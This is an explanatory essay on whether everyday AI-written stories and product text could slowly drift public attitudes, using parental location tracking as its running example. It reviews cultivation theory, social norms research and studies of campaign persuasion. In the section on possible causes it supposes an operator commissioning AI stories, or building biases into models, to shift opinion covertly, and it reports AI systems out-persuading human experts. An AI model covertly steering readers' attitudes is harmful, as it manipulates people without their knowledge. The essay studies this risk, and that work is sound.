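# Slow attitude drift from everyday AI-written content

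## What slow attitude drift is and what it would require

Attitude drift is a gradual change in a population's average attitude that no single event or message explains. One possible source is the ordinary text that AI language models now write in large amounts, such as product pages, advice columns, children's stories and light fiction. Hardly any of this text argues for anything, but the concern is that people who read enough of it could slowly change their minds about what is normal in matters such as privacy, monitoring or AI itself. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) sets out the general argument that millions of people repeatedly consult AI tools, and the output quietly shapes what they come to regard as acceptable or conventional. This has not yet been shown to happen, and the argument depends on several separate facts about texts, readers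 and time.

### A parent checks a phone

Suppose thousands of stories contain a scene like this. A fifteen-year-old girl goes to a friend's house after school. Her father pauses his cooking to glance at her location on his phone, sees that she has arrived, and carries on. The plot is about something else, perhaps a quarrel between the two girls, and neither the characters nor the narrator comments on the tracking.

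The scene is a fairly accurate picture of family life. In the Mott Poll's *Safety or Surveillance* (2026), a national survey from the University of Michigan, 52% of 1,542 American parents said they track the location of a child aged 18 to 25, and 71% of those who track keep the feature on all the time. YouGov (2024) asked 3,432 British adults whether a parent may have a tracking app on a child's phone. As Statista labels the answers, 49% found it acceptable only if the child knows, 41% acceptable either way, and 4% unacceptable.

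The norm also seems to have changed within living memory. *The monitored generation* (Foos and Manning, 2025), an essay for the Nuffield Foundation, argues that parents once saw this kind of monitoring as controlling but now see it as a sign of care, and that a parent who doesn't track may look neglectful. The essay draws on young people's comments and other researchers' work, not on a survey repeated over the years, so it can't establish when the change happened or how large it was. It does cite a 2023 study in which about half of parents and adolescents already reported tracking. Phones that can share a location are enough to explain much of that. Anyone who attributes a further shift to AI-written stories has to show a change beyond what the phones would have caused.

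### Attitudes, beliefs and norms

Four different things could move in this example, and they need not move together.

An attitude is a tendency to judge a particular thing with some degree of favour or disfavour. *Attitudes* (Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues, 2021) takes this definition, the usual one, from the psychologists Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken. "It is fine for parents to track teenagers" expresses an attitude. A belief is the perceived likelihood that a thing has some attribute, for instance that tracking keeps teenagers safer. Outside evidence can settle at least some beliefs, but few attitudes.

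The other two are beliefs about other people. A descriptive norm is what people believe most others do ("most parents track"), and an injunctive norm is what people believe most others approve of ("most parents think you should"). Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren drew this distinction between "is" and "ought" in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990), and pointed out that people easily confuse the two because what most people do is often what most people approve of. Either belief can be wrong. If readers of many tracking stories came to think that 80% of parents track adult children, their descriptive norm would have drifted well above the Mott Poll's 52%, but their own attitude might not have changed.

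Cialdini and his colleagues showed the effect of a descriptive norm in a hospital parking garage. They either covered the floor with litter or swept it clean, put a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car, and watched what 139 returning drivers did with it. 41% of drivers dropped the handbill on the ground when the garage was littered, compared with 11% when it was clean. Nobody had argued for littering, which most people disapprove of. Half the drivers had also passed a confederate of the researchers who dropped a handbill in front of them, which drew their eyes to the floor. The gap between the littered and clean garages was 48 percentage points among those drivers, and 18 among drivers who had seen the confederate only walk by.

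That result is evidence both for and against the idea that the father and his phone could influence readers. Surroundings can influence people without any argument, and some of the influence remains when nobody draws attention to them. But the influence is much weaker then, and the story deliberately leaves the father's phone without comment. Readers also know that the father is made up, whereas a littered floor is evidence of what real people did.

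Attitudes are also not always stable. People sometimes retrieve a stored evaluation and sometimes form one on the spot from what is in front of them or fresh in memory, and Albarracin and colleagues count both as attitudes. A questionnaire given straight after a story may therefore record a judgement that fades within hours. Drift requires a lasting change, either in the stored evaluation or in the material people habitually draw on when they form a new one.

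### How ambient content differs from persuasion, propaganda and misinformation

Ambient content is text that people come across in passing and that does not argue for the attitude it might affect. A newspaper column urging parents to install a tracking app is explicit persuasion, so its readers know what the columnist wants and can refuse. The example of the cooking father is ambient because it contains no request or argument for readers to reject.

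Propaganda is material that somebody spreads to move opinion for a cause. "Ambient" describes the text, not the purpose behind it, so an ambient story may or may not be propaganda. The same story, word for word, could be propaganda if a ministry commissioned it to move opinion, or innocent if a parent generated it at bedtime.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, and an openly fictional story makes no factual claim for a fact-checker to correct. True statements can shift a norm too. When NPR (2026) covered the Michigan survey, its headline announced that most parents use smartphones to track children aged 18 to 25, and asked whether this was healthy. That is a fair report of the survey, and the article discusses the practice without promoting it. A parent who reads no further than the headline still learns that most other parents do this, which is a descriptive norm in its purest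 form. (The figure behind "most" was 52%, in a poll with a margin of error of 1 to 3 points.)

### The size of a small shift

These effects, if they exist, are likely to be small, and researchers measure them on different scales. To compare them, researchers divide the change by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much answers normally vary. *Statistical Thinking for the 21st Century* (Poldrack, 2020) describes the most common version, Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by their SD.

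Suppose two groups rate the acceptability of parental tracking from 0 to 100, and ratings typically have a standard deviation (SD) of 20. The group that read unrelated stories averages 50, and the group that read the tracking stories averages 52. The effect is (52 − 50) / 20, or 0.1 SD. On a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5, a shift of 0.15 points would be the same effect.

If answers follow a bell curve and half the public starts out above the line between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", a shift of 0.1 SD raises that share to about 54%. Most people would not notice such a change in their neighbours, though it could decide a referendum. Fewer people cross the line when it lies near the edge of the curve. The same shift would reduce a minority of 4%, such as the Britons who reject tracking outright, to about 3.2%. A shift of 0.01 SD would move the even split by only 0.4 percentage points,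 less than the margin of error in most polls.

### Five conditions for drift

For the tracking stories to change a population's attitudes, five things have to be true together.

1. Enough of the text exists. What counts is its share of everything people could read about family life, more than the raw number of stories.
2. People read it. A million stories on websites without visitors produce no exposure, which means content that a person actually reads or sees.
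3. Its patterns lean one way. If 60 stories in 100 treat the father's glance as routine, 40 show a daughter furious about it, and both kinds push equally hard, the net push is that of 20 stories.
4. Each exposure has some effect on the average reader, however slight.
5. The effects add up faster than they fade or meet an opposing push.

If any one of these conditions fails completely, there is no drift, even if the other four hold. Evidence that the internet is filling with AI-written text bears on the first condition, but people sometimes treat it as though it established all five.

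The fifth is the least intuitive. If each story moves a reader by *e*, and a fraction *f* of the accumulated shift fades before the next story, the total levels off at *e*/*f*, where each new story only replaces what has faded since the last. With an invented effect of 0.001 SD per story and 1% fading between stories, the ceiling is 0.1 SD, and the reader is halfway there after about 69 stories. With 10% fading, the ceiling is 0.01 SD. Once the total has levelled off, more stories increase it only if they come closer together, which leaves less time for forgetting.

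Psychologists disagree about how often small effects build up. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that a correlation of .05, which corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.1 SD between two groups of equal size, explains very little about a single event but may still have consequences "in the not-very-long run". Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, reply that researchers now use this argument too readily. They accept that repetition can enlarge an effect and that effects can spread from person to person, as when one family installs the app and the neighbours follow. But people also get used to a stimulus and stop responding to it, push back, or return to a set point after a disturbance. Effects can also saturate. In an experiment that Anvari and colleagues describe, passers-by looked up at an empty sky when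 they saw others doing so, but increasing the crowd from five people to as many as fifteen drew few additional imitators. The thousandth tracking story may likewise add little to the effect of the earlier ones.

The statistical paper *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* argues that the classic case for accumulation rests on assumptions that psychological research will rarely meet. It also argues that a long-term effect can be smaller than the one-off effect even when nobody habituates or resists. Researchers therefore have to measure the long-term effect, because they can't forecast it by multiplying a laboratory result by the number of stories a person reads in a year.

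### Three possible causes

None of the five conditions depends on anyone's motive. Readers respond to the text itself, so the same drift could have different causes.

A hidden operator might want slow attitude drift. For example, a government planning wider surveillance could order thousands of family stories that include the father's glance and publish them under invented names.

The default habits of AI models might produce slow attitude drift without any such plan. A writer asks for a warm family story, the model supplies a father who checks the phone because that detail fits the pattern it learned for a caring parent, and ten thousand other writers get much the same father. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, give the most careful account of such a process, which they call recursive semantic normalization. People and institutions adopt machine-written phrasing, then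 reuse and keep it until it helps settle how a community talks. They separate generation (what the model produces) from selection, uptake and persistence, which depend on people, and they insist on distinguishing machine-caused change from change that would have happened anyway. Their paper is conceptual and concerns wording and meaning, so it applies to attitudes only by analogy. Grisold and Schneider's evidence comes from 50,000 simulated group discussions in which language models also played the human participants, so it can suggest hypotheses about people but cannot confirm them.

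Commercial incentives are the remaining candidate. Foos and Manning argue that technology companies know how hard parents find it to give up control, and build tools that let them put off doing so indefinitely. A company that sells such a tool has an obvious reason to sponsor stories that present tracking as loving. A publisher paid by the click has less of an agenda and may print whatever version of family life keeps people reading.

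The causes can also combine. Grisold and Schneider cite reports that governments deliberately build biases into AI models. In that case, an operator's choice would become a model's default, and writers who used the model would pass it on to the public without knowing. The effect on readers would be the same, but the remedy would differ, because exposing a network of fake authors does not remove a bias from a model that honest authors use.

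### Four views

Proponents of cultivation theory think that patterns repeated across many stories shape what people believe about the world over years. Sceptics about media effects think exposure changes attitudes very little. Some researchers of AI-written text think the default habits of models will cause drift without anyone intending it. Others worry more that a hidden operator could cause it on purpose.

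These four views address two different questions. Cultivation theorists and sceptics disagree about whether a story has any effect on readers and whether such effects build up. The other two views are about why the text would lean one way, and they could both be correct. Under either view, the lean can do harm only if it affects readers, which would mean the sceptics are at least partly wrong.

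## Cultivation theory and the case that repeated stories shape belief

George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, developed cultivation theory in the late 1960s and 1970s to explain the influence of American television. It is the most developed argument that a story detail like the father checking his phone could affect what readers believe, because it concerns stories that make no argument and that audiences know are fictional. Half a century of surveys has found a weak but persistent association between watching television and believing that the world resembles what it shows. Researchers still disagree about how much of that association television causes.

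### Counting what the stories show

Gerbner started the Cultural Indicators Project in 1967 with a study for a US commission on violence. *Audience Research*, from the Museum of Broadcast Communications, describes the project's three parts. Institutional process analysis studies the pressures on the companies that choose, produce and distribute stories. Message system analysis counts what appears in a large body of those stories. Cultivation analysis surveys the audience to find out whether people who watch more television hold beliefs closer to what it shows.

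The counting took a lot of work. Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980), in *Violence profile no. 11*, describe how they taped a week of network drama each year and trained 12 to 16 coders for about four weeks. Two pairs of coders watched every programme separately, so that the team could check whether they agreed. They recorded any clear act of physical violence, including slapstick and scripted accidents, but left out insults and empty threats. The team then added five figures together:

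Violence Index = %P + 2(R/P) + 2(R/H) + %V + %K

Here %P is the percentage of programmes that contain violence, R/P and R/H are the numbers of violent episodes per programme and per hour, %V is the percentage of major characters who commit or suffer violence, and %K is the percentage who kill or are killed. The two rates count double because they are small and would otherwise hardly affect the total. The index stood at 174 in 1979 and averaged 178 over thirteen years, so somebody who watched throughout the 1970s saw about the same level of violence every year.

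Gerbner's team cared about this overall pattern and had little interest in single programmes. In a normal persuasion experiment, researchers show a message to one group but not another, then compare the two. That design suits an advertisement, but nearly every American had watched television since childhood, so there was no comparable group who had never seen it. A steady supply of similar stories might also maintain a belief that would otherwise have faded or changed, and a before-and-after test would show no effect. The team accepted that viewers interpret any one episode differently, and looked for what remained once those differences cancelled out. By this reasoning, one story about a daughter who is furious about the tracking app matters little if in the next two hundred stories the father glances at his phone and carries on cooking.

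*Life according to television* (Bilandzic and Rössler, 2004) sets out two assumptions on which cultivation theory depends. The first is that content is fairly uniform, which Gerbner expected because producers who want a mass audience all appeal to the same widely shared values. The second is that viewing is unselective, so people watch whatever is on at their usual hour. If both hold, heavy viewers will meet television's common patterns whichever programmes they prefer.

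### A cultivation differential

To test for cultivation, Gerbner's team first needed a "television answer", the reply someone would give if the real world were like the one on screen. In prime-time drama from 1969 to 1976, 64% of major characters committed or suffered violence. The team therefore asked people whether their chance of being involved in violence in any given week was closer to one in ten or one in a hundred, and counted "one in ten" as the television answer.

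Both answers to the question are far too high for violent crime. The highest real-world estimate the team cited was 3.3 violent crimes a year per 100 people over the age of twelve, or about one per 1,600 people a week. The question therefore measures which of two exaggerations people prefer, and choosing the larger one is weak evidence that they have mistaken what they see on television for real life.

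The cultivation differential is the percentage of heavy viewers who give the television answer minus the percentage of light viewers who give it. For example, Gerbner's team combined three questions about trust into a Mean World Index: whether most people would take advantage of you if they got the chance, whether you can't be too careful in dealing with people, and whether people are mostly just looking out for themselves. In a chapter of *Media Effects* (Bryant and Zillmann, 2002), Gerbner and four colleagues used national surveys from 1980, 1983 and 1986 to report the share of Americans who gave the mistrustful answer to at least two of the three.

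| Education | Light viewers | Heavy viewers | Cultivation differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some college | 28% | 43% | 15 points |
| No college | 53% | 53% | 0 points |

Among people who had been to college, heavy television viewers were much more likely to distrust others. Gerbner called this outlook the "mean world" syndrome. Viewers rarely hear in television dramas that strangers are untrustworthy, so if they learned this from television, they inferred it from the violence.

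Researchers distinguish first-order effects, which are changes in how common people think something is, from second-order effects, which are changes in their broader attitudes or values. The question about one in ten tests for a first-order effect, and the Mean World Index tests for a second-order one. In the tracking example, a first-order effect would change a reader's descriptive norm. Attitude drift requires a second-order effect, which in this example would be a growing conviction that good parents ought to track their children.

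Some of the reported second-order effects concern family life, and not all are gloomy. The chapter in Bryant and Zillmann describes a 1999 study in which heavy viewers were more willing than light viewers to accept single parenthood, after the researchers controlled for other differences between the groups. Single parents were more common on television at the time than in real life, and they typically had plenty of money and live-in help.

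### Mainstreaming and resonance

The zero in the table is a problem for a simple version of the theory, in which more viewing should produce more mistrust in every group. Gerbner's team explained it with what they called mainstreaming, the idea that heavy viewing draws different groups towards a common outlook. On this account, people who already share that outlook stay where they are, and people who hold a more extreme view may move towards it. The two education groups in the table are 25 points apart among light viewers and only 10 points apart among heavy viewers.

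Political labels follow the same pattern. In surveys from 1994 to 1998, 70% of Republicans who watched an hour or less of television a day called themselves conservative, compared with 50% of those who watched four hours or more. Among Democrats, 48% of light viewers and 36% of heavy viewers called themselves liberal. Heavy viewers shared an outlook that leaned right on questions such as abortion and minority rights, rather than falling at a simple midpoint, but they also wanted both more social services and lower taxes.

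If AI-written stories had a mainstreaming effect, the average attitude to parental tracking might hardly change. Parents who found tracking intrusive would become more relaxed about it, those keenest on tracking would become less keen, and these shifts would partly cancel out. A survey that reported only the average would miss most of the change.

Gerbner's team also proposed the opposite pattern, which they called resonance, in which the effect is strongest among people whose own lives resemble television because they get a "double-dose" of the same message. Among low-income city residents, whom the team presumed to live in high-crime areas, the correlation between viewing and fearful answers was .26. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association, and .26 is large for this field.

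Together, mainstreaming and resonance can explain almost any result. In the 1979 survey, 84% of people with low incomes gave the "one in ten" answer whether they watched a little television or a lot, and Gerbner and colleagues took this as a sign of mainstreaming. They took the correlation of .26 among low-income city residents in the same survey as a sign of resonance. Both explanations could be true, but nobody had predicted which one would apply to poorer viewers. Gerbner's team acknowledged that the 84% might have stayed flat because so high a figure has little room to rise. They also wrote that positive and negative correlations could each count as evidence of cultivation, depending on where a group started.

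Mainstreaming is more convincing when researchers can predict it in advance. Heavy viewers had preferred the label "moderate" every year since 1975, according to the chapter in Bryant and Zillmann, so the preference was probably not an accident of one survey. But this doesn't show that television caused it.

### Why a made-up example might count

Viewers know that a police drama is fiction, so it is not obvious why it should affect their beliefs about real crime. The psychologist L. J. Shrum offered the most influential explanation. When people judge how common something is, they usually rely on the examples that come to mind most easily instead of searching their memory thoroughly, and heavy viewers have plenty of examples from television. Shrum argued that people do not usually consider where an example came from. A reader who would never mistake the cooking father for a real person could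 still think of him when a pollster asks how many parents track their children.

Shrum's main evidence is that heavy viewers tend to answer such questions faster than light viewers, as expected if television has made the relevant examples easy to recall. Their answers also lean toward what television portrays. But people also answer quickly when they hold a firm opinion, wherever it came from. Gerbner's own team took Shrum's results to suggest that television may strengthen attitudes without necessarily changing them.

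Bilandzic and Rössler point out that surveys encourage this kind of shortcut, because respondents are not very involved and often want the interview to end. That could make the effect look bigger in surveys than it is in ordinary life. A mother deciding whether to put a tracking app on her son's phone has more reason to think carefully than somebody answering the fortieth question of a poll, and she may draw on her friends' experience more than on stories. Shrum's account also explains first-order judgements better than second-order ones. Easily recalled examples can lead her to think that tracking is common, but she still has to decide whether it is right.

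A rival explanation is that some viewers forget that what they remember was fiction. Marie-Louise Mares found in 1996 that people who tended to confuse fictional programmes with reality saw the world as meaner and more violent, although Shrum later interpreted her data differently. If the effect depends on this confusion, AI-written stories should have little influence on readers who keep fact and fiction apart. But if it only requires that people don't consider where an example came from, labelling the stories as fiction may do little to protect readers.

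### How large the association is

Researchers have pooled cultivation studies using meta-analysis, a statistical method for averaging results across studies. Morgan and Shanahan, who both worked with Gerbner, covered the first twenty years of research and found an average correlation of about .09 between viewing and giving the television answer. In 2021 they and Erik Hermann combined 3,842 results from 406 independent samples and found an average of .107. The figure had barely changed over the decades, even though television had changed enormously.

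Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other. The square of .107 is 0.0114, so differences in viewing account for about 1.1% of the differences in people's answers. The rest is associated with everything else in their lives and with measurement error.

The same result looks more substantial as a difference between groups. Suppose that viewing and beliefs both follow bell curves, and that the public is split into a heavier-viewing half and a lighter-viewing half. The average member of the heavier half is about 0.8 SD above the mean for viewing and the average member of the lighter half is about 0.8 SD below it, so the halves are 1.6 SD apart. Their difference in belief is then 1.6 × .107, or about 0.17 SD. On the 100-point scale from the tracking example, with its SD of 20, that is 3.4 points. If half of the public held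 the television view, about 53.4% of the heavier half would hold it, compared with 46.6% of the lighter half.

The correlation already includes whatever accumulated over many years of watching, so 0.17 SD is not the effect of one story or one year.

The association also seems to hold for social media. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023), a meta-analysis of 460 results from 66 samples, found an average correlation of .123 between social media use and a variety of attitudes and beliefs. The correlation was higher in younger samples and lower in studies that measured active use. It was also higher when studies measured exposure to a specific kind of content than when they measured general use. This reverses the 2021 finding for television, where total viewing predicted beliefs better than viewing of a particular genre did. The difference makes sense if what people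 see on social media varies more than what they saw on television, because time online would then be a weaker indicator of what a person has seen.

### What else could explain it

People who watch a lot of television have, on average, lower incomes and less education than people who watch little, and people in those circumstances often have good reasons to be wary of others. Viewing and mistrust could therefore be correlated even if television had no influence.

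Early cultivation studies usually controlled for one characteristic at a time. They compared heavy and light viewers with similar incomes, then separately compared those of similar age. But two people with the same income may still differ in education and neighbourhood. In 1980 the sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed the surveys that Gerbner's team had used, controlling for several characteristics at once, and Michael Hughes did much the same that year. According to Jamieson and Romer's *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas* (2014), both found that the cultivation effects disappeared. Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald had already found in Toronto that heavy viewing no longer predicted fear once they accounted for neighbourhood crime.

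Gerbner and colleagues conceded that controlling for several variables at once seemed to remove the overall association between viewing and alienation, but replied that there could still be a real effect in one group. With all their controls applied, the correlation was −.03 for people who had not finished high school, .01 for high-school graduates and .14 for people with some college education. They read this as mainstreaming, because educated people started out the least alienated and so had the furthest to move. They interpreted the Toronto result as resonance.

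The reply may be right, but the evidence for it is not very strong. The correlation of .14 comes from about 240 people, and the researchers singled out that group after critics had found no effect overall. Their evidence on mistrust was better. Viewing correlated with the Mean World Index at .12, and the correlation shrank under simultaneous controls but did not disappear. Hirsch's criticism seriously weakened some of the original findings but did not refute all of them.

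The direction of cause is another difficulty, since fearful people may watch more television because they are afraid to go out in the evening. According to McGraw Hill's *Cultivation Analysis*, cultivation theorists respond by asking where the fear came from. That is a poor answer, since people can become fearful after a burglary or because of what their parents told them. The chapter in Bryant and Zillmann goes further and dismisses the question of which comes first as "misleading and irrelevant", because people are born into a world with television and their viewing and outlook develop together. This may be a fair description of growing up in the 1970s, but anyone who wants to know whether different stories would have produced different attitudes still needs to know which comes first.

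If viewers learn about crime from television, crime drama should be more strongly associated with beliefs about crime than soap operas are. Bilandzic and Rössler reviewed nine studies of crime programmes, and seven found no positive correlation between watching them and holding the expected beliefs. In six of the nine, other genres had the stronger association. This may be compatible with the view that television's overall pattern shapes belief, but it is also what one would expect if anxious people watched soap operas to escape. Researchers may also have misjudged the lesson of crime drama. The police usually win, so viewers might conclude that they are safe. A reader could likewise learn from the tracking story that tracking is normal, or that the streets are so dangerous that a loving father has to check.

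Jamieson and Romer tracked the whole country over time instead of comparing heavy and light viewers. They counted violent sequences in 475 hours of popular American drama from 1972 to 2010. The rate fell from 6.5 an hour in 1972 to 1.4 in 1996, then rose to 3.7 by 2010. They compared this rate with 25 Gallup surveys that asked whether people were afraid to walk alone at night near their homes. After removing long-term trends and controlling for the crime rate and perceptions of local crime, they found that each additional violent sequence per hour was associated with an increase of about one percentage point in the share of people who were afraid.

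A country's income and education change too slowly to explain these ups and downs. Fearful viewers choosing violent programmes can't easily explain them either, unless producers respond to public fear within the same year. But 25 surveys are not many, and before the researchers added the other variables, the correlation between the two detrended series was only .22 and not statistically significant.

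The study also found that violent drama predicted fear but not whether people thought crime in their area was increasing. This was surprising for cultivation theory because Gerbner had expected television to make people afraid by convincing them that the world was dangerous. Jamieson and Romer suggest that viewers absorb the emotion of the drama while keeping a fairly realistic idea of crime. By analogy, stories about tracking could make parents feel uneasy without the app even if they still estimated accurately how many other parents use it.

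### Problems of measurement and publication

W. James Potter, a communication researcher, published critiques of the theory over more than twenty years, including one in 2014. Bilandzic and Rössler report his objection that Gerbner simply assumed that television content is uniform and that viewers are unselective, though researchers can test both claims. The crime rates and occupations shown on television differ by genre, and viewers have preferences.

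Potter (1994), in *Cultivation Theory and Research*, concentrated on how researchers measured viewing, which was always by asking people to report it, never by observing it directly. When Robert Hawkins and Suzanne Pingree had the same people keep a diary and rate how often they watched each type of programme, the two measures agreed poorly for everything except cartoons. Definitions of heavy viewing also varied between studies. One study required four hours a day and another three. A third counted 10 to 19 hours a week as heavy, or less than three hours a day, so the same people would have been light or medium viewers in other studies.

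The theorists answer that only relative viewing matters, so each sample needs its own dividing lines. That is reasonable, but it gives researchers some freedom to choose the lines that produce the largest differential. Correlations that use the number of hours avoid this problem. Poor memory is harder to deal with. Random mistakes in recalling viewing make a correlation look smaller than it is, so the real association could be larger than .107. Mistakes related to people's moods or opinions could instead make it look larger than it is. The 2021 meta-analysis found larger correlations in questionnaire studies than in studies that collected data in other ways, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

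Publication bias may have inflated the average too. Journals prefer positive results, and small studies that find nothing can easily go unpublished. The 2021 meta-analysis found larger effects in small samples, which is a typical sign of this bias, but small studies can also differ from large ones for other reasons, such as younger or more uniform participants. Journals have still published many failures to replicate, as the Museum of Broadcast Communications notes. The true average is probably somewhat below .107, but it would take a very large number of missing studies to bring it to zero. If most of the published studies share the same uncontrolled differences between heavy and light viewers, averaging them doesn't remove the error.

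Supporters of the theory say they would expect the correlation to be small, and that it is still important. Even light viewers may watch for several hours a day and talk to people who watch more, so comparing light and heavy viewers misses whatever television has done to both. Supporters add, in a chapter in Bryant and Zillmann, that a change of a few degrees in average temperature can bring an ice age. These are good reasons not to dismiss a small effect, but they don't help to show that the correlation is causal. The argument about light viewers also creates a problem for the theory, because a survey comparing viewers can't detect an influence that reaches everyone equally, and researchers can't count an undetected effect as evidence.

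### From television to AI-written text

Gerbner developed his theory when three networks dominated American television. A few companies made the stories, large audiences saw the same ones, and researchers could at least ask people how many hours they watched. AI-written text differs on all three points, to varying degrees.

Cultivation may depend little on the number of publishers. When cable television divided the audience among more channels, cultivation theorists argued that the new channels mostly offered more of the same, and that cultivation would continue as long as the messages did not change. By this logic, a million independent authors could have the effect of a single network if they all used a few models that produce similar stories. Message system analysis could help to show whether their stories are in fact similar. Researchers can collect a large number of AI-written stories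 and count how often they repeat details, such as a father checking his phone or his daughter objecting.

Researchers studying AI-written text would find it harder to know which stories to count. Gerbner's team could tape a week of network drama and be confident that a large part of the country had seen it. AI-written text has no broadcast schedule, and a bedtime story generated for one child may reach only two people. Cultivation doesn't require everyone to read the same story, only stories with the same pattern, but readers have more choice than viewers with three channels did. If the results for social media are a guide, the kind of text people read would therefore predict their attitudes better than the total time they spend reading.

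The most serious difference between television and AI-written text is that exposure to AI-written text is harder to measure. Every cultivation differential depends on separating heavy from light viewers, and even a forgetful viewer can say roughly how long the television was on. Readers often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a page, so they could only guess how much AI-written text they read on an average day. Their exposure is also likely to be far smaller than the gap between one hour of television a day and four. Even that gap, kept up for years, may shift beliefs by at most a few tenths of a standard deviation.

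## The case that media exposure changes attitudes very little

Cultivation surveys can't show whether television caused heavy viewers' beliefs. Political campaigns allow a better test because they can choose at random which voters to contact. Researchers have run dozens of these experiments, and in general elections they have mostly found that contact changes hardly anyone's vote. If professionals with an explicit message and a large budget achieve so little, it is hard to see why an incidental detail in an AI-written story, such as a father glancing at his phone, would achieve more.

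### Receiving and accepting

The political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, which means taking it in as well as coming across it, and must then accept it. The chances of the two steps multiply:

P(persuaded) = P(receives) × P(accepts, having received)

Zaller thought the two steps of persuasion, receiving a message and accepting it, often work against each other. People who follow politics closely receive many messages but know enough to reject the ones that conflict with their views. People who ignore politics would be easier to convince, but few messages reach them.

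*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to estimate what a persuasive chatbot could do in an election. The researchers first paid people to talk to a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition rate at public colleges. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The researchers then advertised chatbot conversations on Meta's platforms, offering $1 to anyone who took part. Of the 8,253 people the advert reached, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

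The chance of receiving the message was therefore 73 in 8,253, or 0.88%. Multiplying that by the lasting effect of 5 percentage points gives 0.044 points, or about one person in 2,260. The chatbot would have persuaded fewer than four of the people who saw the advert. The effect among paid participants is more than a hundred times as large because all of them had already agreed to talk. Even 0.044 points may be too high, since paid participants seemed more engaged in the transcripts than people who came through Meta.

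Estimates like this depend heavily on how much of a laboratory effect remains outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate that share for a video advert. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the 1% and concluded that adverts cost about $100 per persuaded voter, compared with $48 to $74 for chatbots. With the median answer, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than chatbots.

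### What campaigns achieve

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field studies of American campaigns with nine of their own. In their new experiments, canvassers from Working America visited voters who had already filled in a long survey on many subjects. Voters who answered the door heard either the case for a candidate or an unrelated message, and later completed more surveys. Because everyone compared had spoken to a canvasser, a failure to reach people could not explain a lack of effect.

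The earlier studies, which covered mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, gave these averages:

| Type of election and contact | Effect on vote, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
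| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 percentage points is about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman treat one percentage point in an evenly split race as 0.02 SD, so this effect is roughly 0.003 SD. Their experiments close to the 2016 election averaged −0.005 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.04 SD either way. Unpublished work would probably not change this conclusion, since the researchers learned of at least five more experiments that found no effect and that nobody had written up.

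When researchers pick voters at random to receive a campaign's messages, an opponent doesn't know who they are and can't aim its reply at them alone. The small effects therefore can't be explained, as they often are, by opposing messages simply cancelling out. Kalla and Broockman argue instead that competition makes each message less effective. Late in a general election, voters know each candidate's party and have already heard most of the arguments, so they learn little from another leaflet. Earlier on, or when the ballot shows no party, a message can still make a difference.

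Some evidence supports this version. In Ohio, canvassing in late August and early September raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 0.12 SD, but the effect had disappeared by election day. In North Carolina, after talking about the presidential and Senate races, canvassers also handed out leaflets about two other races. The leaflets shifted opinion by 0.18 SD in a court race without party labels and by 0.07 SD in the race for governor, though the samples were too small to be confident that the effects differed.

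Like ballot measures, parental tracking has no party label, so the 3.23-point effect for ballot measures (about 0.065 SD) is a better guide to it than the near-zero effect for general elections. But the ballot-measure voters received an explicit argument, and the tracking story doesn't contain one.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, made sure people received the message and measured only whether they accepted it. During 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, they randomly assigned Americans to watch either one or two current campaign adverts or a car insurance advert, then asked what they thought of the candidates. Over 90% of those assigned to campaign adverts remembered seeing one. Across 59 experiments with 49 adverts and 34,000 people, the average advert changed a candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale,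 or about 0.03 SD if the ratings had an SD of 1.5. The effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

The researchers found little sign that the small average hid large effects in opposite directions. Attack adverts worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree. Adverts also worked no better in the primaries than in the general election, which fits poorly with Kalla and Broockman's explanation.

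The pattern holds for real votes as well as survey answers. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital adverts that appeared more than 1.1 million times and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

### Why people might be hard to influence

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a reason to expect such results in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people are much less gullible than popular accounts suggest, since anyone who believed whatever they heard would be easy to exploit. People compare a new claim with what they already believe, look at the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. They usually reject a stranger's claim if it conflicts with their beliefs and comes without good reasons. Mercier calls this open vigilance, because the same checks allow people to accept a surprising claim when the reasons are good.

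Recent experiments suggest that AI models can often get past these checks. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers across nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were also almost three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity. The researchers attribute the advantage mainly to how quickly AI can supply information. That fits Mercier's theory fairly well, because people who weigh reasons should be more persuaded when they are given more of them.

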